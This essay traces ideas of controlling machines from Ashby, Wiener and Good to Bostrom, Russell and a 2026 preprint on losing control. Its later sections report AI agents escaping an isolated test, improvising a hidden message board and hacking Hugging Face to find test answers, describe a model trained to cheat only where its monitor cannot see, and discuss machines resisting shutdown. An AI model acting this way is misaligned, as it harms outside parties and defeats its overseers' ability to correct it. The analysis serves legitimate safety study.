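In the 1956 essay, Ashby applied this idea to government. He thought that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding" and could not expect a genius to rescue them, since intelligence tests had never found an IQ above 200. A machine might do better by amplifying their choices, as a thermostat amplifies its builder's. People would state the conditions they wanted, and the machine would search for a way of organising society that met them. His example conditions were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and more than £500 a year for every family. Like the homeostat,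 the machine would keep making changes until all three held.

Ashby answered the objection that the search would take too long, but he did not discuss whether it might succeed in a way that nobody wanted. A government could meet all three conditions by conscripting the unemployed, paying them £501 a year and putting the whole country under curfew. Ashby's machine would stop searching if it found this arrangement, because it could reject only arrangements that broke one of the conditions.

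### Wiener's warning

This danger is the subject of Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*. Wiener began, like Ashby, by rejecting the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that its maker has not put in. His evidence was that checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued as follows:

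1. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it did only after it has finished.
2. People control things by feedback, so a way of stopping the machine is useless to them without the information that they ought to stop it. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no sense of his body's position.
3. The machine pursues the goal that people gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind.
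4. If they cannot interfere in time, they must therefore make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning those games did not match what its country wanted, it might destroy the country while winning under the rules.

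He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This example is weaker, because the owner could have checked his stock during those six months. The argument applies best to actions that are both fast and irreversible. Wiener's wartime work involved the same kind of action, since nobody can correct a shell after the gun has fired, but the article doesn't mention gunnery, so this is only a resemblance.

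Wiener also argued that slavery, leaving aside its cruelty, is self-contradictory, because a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and nobody can be completely both. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. This danger comes from the slave having wishes of his own, unlike the danger of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner asked.

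### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* that September. His checkers program was the best-known example of a machine that outplayed its programmer. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

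Samuel had a good answer to the comparison with slaves, because a program that plays checkers has no wishes for anyone to suppress. But he did not answer the argument about purpose, which assumes that the machine has only the goal its programmer specified. His phrase about subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's argument. A machine told only to make bottles may derive the further aim of keeping the production line running, which would conflict with an owner who wanted to stop it.

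In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later view of automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". But stating a goal badly is one of our shortcomings, so on this point Wiener had changed less by 1960 than Samuel supposed. The absence of disasters by 1981 was also weak evidence against his fears, because few machines then could do much that people couldn't undo. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener himself attributed the danger to people, calling it "essentially intellectual laziness".

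### Good's docile machine

Jack Good, the Ratio Club's codebreaking statistician, spoke to the club in October 1953 on the principles of rational judgement, according to Husbands and Holland. In 1965 he published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which argues roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity.
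2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and there would be an "intelligence explosion".
4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If every later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the machine will have completed only three after ten years. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which would happen.

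Good's condition that the machine be docile is strange, because he expected the machine to explain how people should control it. They would then have to judge advice from something that by definition outthinks them. If they could not judge it, they would be relying on the docility that the advice was meant to secure. Wiener had denied that complete subservience and complete intelligence go together, and Good's machine would need much of both.

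Good's argument resembles Ashby's idea of a regulator that builds a better regulator. Good may have known the idea, because both men belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club where Ashby spoke on statistical machinery in 1951 and Walter spoke on Ashby's *Design for a Brain* in 1952. But their shared membership is not evidence that Good borrowed from Ashby, and Turing is at least as likely a source. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as they do in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

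### Bostrom's principal and agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped establish the phrase "control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He drew on the distinction in economics between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent may have different interests and usually knows more about the work. A landlord who pays a builder by the day, for instance, cannot easily tell whether the roof needed five days. Bostrom identified two problems of this kind in AI. The first is between the people who fund a project and those who develop the machine, and is familiar from other industries. The second, which he called the control problem, is between the developers and the machine.

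He divided the remedies into two groups. Developers can limit what the machine can do, for example by isolating it or fitting tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Or they can try to shape its goals. Testing alone is not enough, because a machine clever enough to recognise a test may behave well until nobody can stop it.

Ashby also separated choosing the target from pursuing it, but his regulator simply pursued the target it was given. He worried that it would have too few responses, whereas Bostrom worried that a machine with plenty of responses might use them for some other purpose. Even without a will in Samuel's sense, a machine with a badly stated goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

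### Russell's uncertain machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to remove that reason in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes his central challenge as aligning a machine's objectives with human values, rather than intelligence itself. Russell thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain of what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

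Suppose an assistant program has found a cheap flight that its owner could not cancel once booked. The program estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants the flight. Booking is worth 50 to her if she wants it and −50 if she doesn't. The program can book, do nothing or ask her.

| The program's choice | She wants it (60%) | She doesn't (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | +50 | −50 | 10 |
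| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | +50 | 0 | 30 |

The program should ask, because her answer will prevent the bad booking and allow the good one. If it were certain that she wanted the flight, her answer would not change its decision. Likewise, a machine that is unsure of its goal can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do harm, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

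The program can lose this reason to ask as it becomes more certain of what its owner wants. Suppose the time and annoyance of a question reduce the value to her by 5. When the program is 60 per cent sure that she wants the flight, asking is still worth 25. At 95 per cent, booking is worth 45 and asking only 42.5, so the program books without asking.

The owner may also make mistakes. Suppose asking is free again, but she gives the right answer only with probability *q*. At 60 per cent, asking is then worth 50*q* − 20, which is more than 10 only if *q* is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the program should defer only while it estimates that she is more likely to be right than it is. It will stop deferring if it rates its own judgment of what she wants above hers, even if that rating is wrong. Russell's proposal therefore depends on the machine estimating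 its own uncertainty accurately.

### Command or steering?

The questions of who sets the goal, who detects the error and what changes in response show how differently these writers thought of control.

| Writer | Who sets the goal? | Who or what detects the error? | What changes? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | People, beforehand | The machine | How society is organised | Command |
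| Wiener | People, who may state it badly | People, if they have time | The machine's actions or its goal | Steering |
| Samuel | The programmer | The programmer | The program | Command |
| Good | People, if the machine is docile | People, on the machine's advice | The machine's design | Command |
| Bostrom | The developers | Developers and tripwires | The machine's powers or motives | Command |
| Russell | People, through their preferences | People, by objecting | The machine's estimate of the goal | Steering |

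Ashby is the hardest to place. His machine steers by trial and error through a society nobody fully understands, but it holds that society to a target people fix at the start. Wiener wanted people to keep correcting their machines, and demanded an exact statement of purpose only when they could not.

Russell's machine treats an order as evidence of what somebody wants, so it may sometimes have good reason to do something else. However, only the machine is supposed to adapt. The person resembles a homeostat unit whose settings Ashby had fixed so that the other units had to adjust to it. Pickering admires mutual adaptation, but Russell has a good reason to avoid it, because a machine that could change people's preferences might find it easier to make them want what it was already doing.

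### What later writers inherited

Two of the connections are well documented. Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose and builds his argument on it, and Bostrom quotes Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. Wiener also cited Butler's prediction that machines might come to control mankind. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that newspapers presented him as a new, better-educated Butler. The fear of machines taking control is therefore older than cybernetics. Wiener added an explanation of how people could lose control of a machine that has no will of its own, and Russell took it from him.

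Bostrom's principal and agent come from economics. Russell's calculation comes from the theory of rational decision, to which Good contributed a proof in 1967 that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Neither argument depends on Ashby's theorems. Shannon and McCarthy, two of the founders of AI, edited the volume in which Ashby's 1956 essay appeared, so they had the opportunity to learn from him, but this doesn't show that they did.

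Other writers seem to have arrived at Wiener's worry independently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes a strong overlap between Wiener's article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Another post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, finds parallels with the concerns of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both posts suggest that people in these circles did not commonly think of Wiener as their source, though some may have read him.

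They may also share a source in folklore. Wiener illustrated his argument with the sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot stop an enchanted broom from fetching water, and with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Anyone who knew such stories could have drawn the same warning about machines from them.

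## Can steering replace command in controlling AI?

Bostrom and Russell asked how developers can limit a machine's powers or shape its goals. Chin and colleagues begin instead with the people who hope to stay in control. In a July 2026 preprint, they complain that writers who warn about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. By their definition, people are in control if they can set goals they have a plausible chance of attaining, and can reliably achieve them. Power over other things matters only as a means to achieving those goals, so a great harvest is not enough for a farmer who wants to eat but cannot cook.

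For people to be in control, whether their goals are met must also depend on what they do. Someone who wants the sun to rise gets what they want without controlling the sunrise, and a gambler who wins the lottery does so by luck.

### Four requirements

Drawing on Wiener, Ashby and management theory, Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control:

1. People must be able to set goals and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save her holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose it if she insists on the original one.
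2. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to classify her accurately or predict her path.
3. They need requisite variety in their responses, and they must be willing to use it. A heater may fail in a blizzard it could have coped with because its owner, to save fuel, never lets it run at full power.
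4. The goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for scanning parcels at the right address, a driver can collect the bonus and keep the parcels.

They use "variety" more loosely than Ashby, applying it to the power of a heater and the length of a fire hose, whereas his law concerns only the number of responses. A heater with fifty weak settings has more variety than one with two settings, off and very hot, but the simpler heater may be the one that keeps the house warm in a blizzard. So the law does not prove their requirement, though it is hard to deny that a controller needs enough of the right responses.

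Variety and alignment can also conflict. A company that makes its drivers follow a fixed route can manage them easily, but they can't adapt when a flood closes the road. Chin and colleagues think a company can usually do better by setting limits and incentives and leaving the rest to the drivers. They compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep.

Some social theorists would not call this control. Watson and Brezovec, whose work the preprint discusses, argue that nobody can command a political system from outside. People can only disturb it and see how it reacts, so they should aim for "attunement" to its own logic, which is close to Pickering's idea of acting with the world. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who watches how a system works, and intervenes in ways that reliably produce the outcome they want, controls it, if imperfectly. They are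 right that attunement and control use much the same methods. But the shepherd chooses the pasture without the sheep having a say, and someone who manages people by attunement could likewise choose their goals for them.

The definition has a weakness: it lets people decide which goals are plausible, so they can gain control by wanting less. A prisoner who gives up hope of release and aims only to finish a book every week sets goals and achieves them. Chin and colleagues could answer that he has lost control of something more important, since they count it as a failure when a new goal undermines a higher one. But the highest goals can change too. If a recommendation program gradually leads a user to want only what it recommends, she will get everything she wants, and the definition does not distinguish her from somebody who changed her mind freely.

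### Losing control when no machine gains it

Most definitions of losing control are about the AI system. Somani and colleagues apply the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with possibly catastrophic results. Chin and colleagues, who quote this definition, think people can also lose control when no AI gains any. For example, forging evidence with AI takes much less work than checking it. If a court can check 20 exhibits a week and 100 arrive, its backlog grows by 80 a week, even if every program that produced a forgery did exactly what its user asked.

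They also describe an outage in December 2025, when an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, disrupting it for over 13 hours. The agent did not take control of anything, but customers could not use the service.

People may lose abilities as well. In one experiment in the preprint, participants practised fractions with an AI assistant, and then the researchers withdrew it without warning. These participants solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. This shows a loss only for someone who has to work without help. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people are better at lighting fires because they can buy matches.

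The two kinds of definition give different answers in cases like these:

| Case | Has anyone lost control of an AI system? | Who has lost control of a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A court receives more AI forgeries than it can check | No | The court |
| An agent leaves its test environment, and its operators stop it at once | Yes | The operators, who wanted a contained test |
| An agent shuts down a power station against its operators' orders | Yes | The operators and their customers |

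The wider definition has the advantage of including the court, but it also includes many ordinary failures, and Chin and colleagues accept that people were losing control in this sense long before AI. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a machine needs the narrower definition, because she has to know whether the machine still responds to her. Chin and colleagues also mention a proposal by Stix and colleagues to grade losses of control by severity and duration, which would at least separate minor failures, such as a late parcel, from catastrophes.

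Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the wider view to whole societies. They argue that the incentives inside economies, cultures and states could make each drift away from what people want, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any machine rebelling. For instance, a government that gets most of its money by taxing automated companies has less reason to fear a general strike than one that depends on taxing wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* also quotes an earlier warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. Ashby's plan to govern society by its figures for unemployment, crime and income had the same weakness.

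Their argument covers both relative and absolute losses of power. Suppose a family's income doubles while the income of automated companies grows a hundredfold. The family has less power relative to the companies but can buy more than before. By the preprint's definition, it has gained control, at least until the companies start bidding against it for land.

A critique of these scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. These assumptions may conflict. If AI weakens economies and governments badly enough, there may be nobody able to pay for the next data centre, and progress could stall before people lost all their influence. This is an objection to the scenario as a forecast, but it is not very reassuring, because people would keep some influence as a result of economic and political collapse.

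### Is more control always better?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm asked in 2022 whether people ought to control AI systems if they can, a question others in this debate have not yet asked. People admire self-control, he argued, but think it wrong for one person to control another completely. If an AI system were a person, complete control over it would be wrong too, though losing control of it might be dangerous. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he still finds something distasteful in complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human, because it represents one person's control over another. He would prefer people not to build such robots without a strong reason.

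Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody sensible wants complete control of an AI system, since a machine that needs constant direction would save no work. People want considerable control within limits, and they often accept this kind of control from one another. For example, a teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class, and the head of a research project may check that its members are doing their jobs.

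This reply weakens the comparison with slavery but doesn't refute it. A researcher draws a salary and can resign, both of which help explain why her supervisor's control is acceptable. An AI system can do neither, which doesn't matter if it has no interests, but if it has some, Vacek's examples suggest it would need similar protections. Chin and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because their definition concerns people's control over their own goals and doesn't require control over AI systems.

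### The argument from variety

Some people who write about AI risk think Ashby's law shows that nobody can control a system more capable than themselves. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A regulator with too few responses cannot hold outcomes steady against varied disturbances.
2. A highly capable AI system can act in more ways than people can respond to.
3. When people try to control the system, its actions are the disturbances and they are the regulator.
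4. Therefore they cannot control it.

Chin and colleagues come close to this when they imagine an extreme case in which AI adds more variety to the world than any human institution could handle.

The conclusion does not follow from the law. Suppose an AI system can do a million different things and its overseers have ten responses. In the kind of game Ashby used to derive his law, at least 100,000 outcomes would remain possible. But the overseers, like Ashby's general with his two bridges, may not care about most of the differences between those outcomes. They can let the system write any poem, for example, as long as it doesn't also steal the money in someone's bank account.

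That figure also leaves out protection like the tortoise's shell, which deals with many attacks in the same way. If the overseers manage to disconnect the system from every network, none of the million actions affects anything outside. They can also restrict what reaches them, for example by letting the system answer only yes or no, which leaves two possible messages to deal with instead of a million.

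Restrictions like these make a system less useful, since one that can only say yes or no cannot run a factory. Its overseers will be under pressure to give it more freedom, especially if a competitor has already given its own system more.

People may also be able to control an AI system by choosing its goal and leaving it to work out the steps, because its actions do not have to be disturbances that they must counter. A passenger can choose an airport without knowing how to fly, and rely on the pilot's skill to get there. In Ashby's theory, too, a controller could pick the target and leave a regulator to reach it. This works only if the pilot or the regulator pursues the chosen target, so people would have to ensure that the AI is aligned instead of matching its variety.

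The argument is more convincing as a point about knowledge. In Ashby's game, both players can see the whole table of moves and outcomes. People who oversee a very capable system may not know everything it can do, so they may disconnect one cable and overlook another way out. This makes control harder to guarantee. How much harder depends on the particular system and its surroundings, and the law of requisite variety doesn't help to estimate that.

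### Where steering fails

Steering, like the homeostat's trial and error, works only when people can survive and correct their mistakes. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as one example. It could probably have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Later captains could learn from the sinking, but the passengers who drowned needed someone to have insisted on enough lifeboats before the ship sailed. A rule that every ship must have lifeboat space for everyone on board is a command, and it protects people even when the captain has misjudged the ice.

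A system that adapts to its overseer is also hard to steer. Wiener called this kind of cunning opponent a Manichaean devil. Suppose an AI model can cheat on its tests in 100 ways, and a monitoring program recognises 80 of them. If the developers train the model to avoid whatever the monitor reports, they may end up with a model that cheats only in the other 20 ways. The monitor will then report no cheating, and the developers may think they have succeeded. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because the training corrects only the cheating that the monitor detects.

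There is a good case for command where errors are irreversible or likely to stay hidden. Developers can forbid some actions in advance, require the system to ask permission before taking others, and build barriers in case it does not comply.

But command alone is not enough either. Direct obedience is sometimes dangerous, as in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that stops the moment a passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. A ban also protects people only if the system obeys it or cannot break it, and somebody has to keep checking which of these is true and repair any gaps. So although steering needs fixed limits to rule out fatal errors, those limits need feedback to maintain them.

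### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. They got out, shared information on a message board they had improvised, and looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the agents had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test.

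OpenAI does not explain the incident as a failure of command or of steering, so either label is an interpretation. It can be read as a failure of command because OpenAI set the goal and relied on barriers to block some ways of reaching it, and the barriers did not hold. The agents' recorded reasoning includes the observation that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but this did not stop the attack. On this reading, the remedy is to build stronger barriers and train agents to respect them. OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments more strictly and imposing stricter alignment requirements.

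Steering failed because the people who could have corrected the agents did not get the right information in time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI could stop the tests but did not know that it should, much like Wiener's patient who had no sense of his body's position.

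Outside evidence on those earlier warnings is limited. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The explanation of what went wrong in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which missed the warnings.

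The test's goals were also part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. Chin and colleagues' first requirement is that somebody must be able to drop a goal that is out of reach, and OpenAI could have met it by rewarding agents for honestly reporting that they could not solve a task. The agents still would not have chosen their own goals, because OpenAI would have decided what counted as an acceptable answer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

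Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face had not set the agents' goal and could not call off the test. It could defend its own servers, but it depended on OpenAI to stop the attack at its source.
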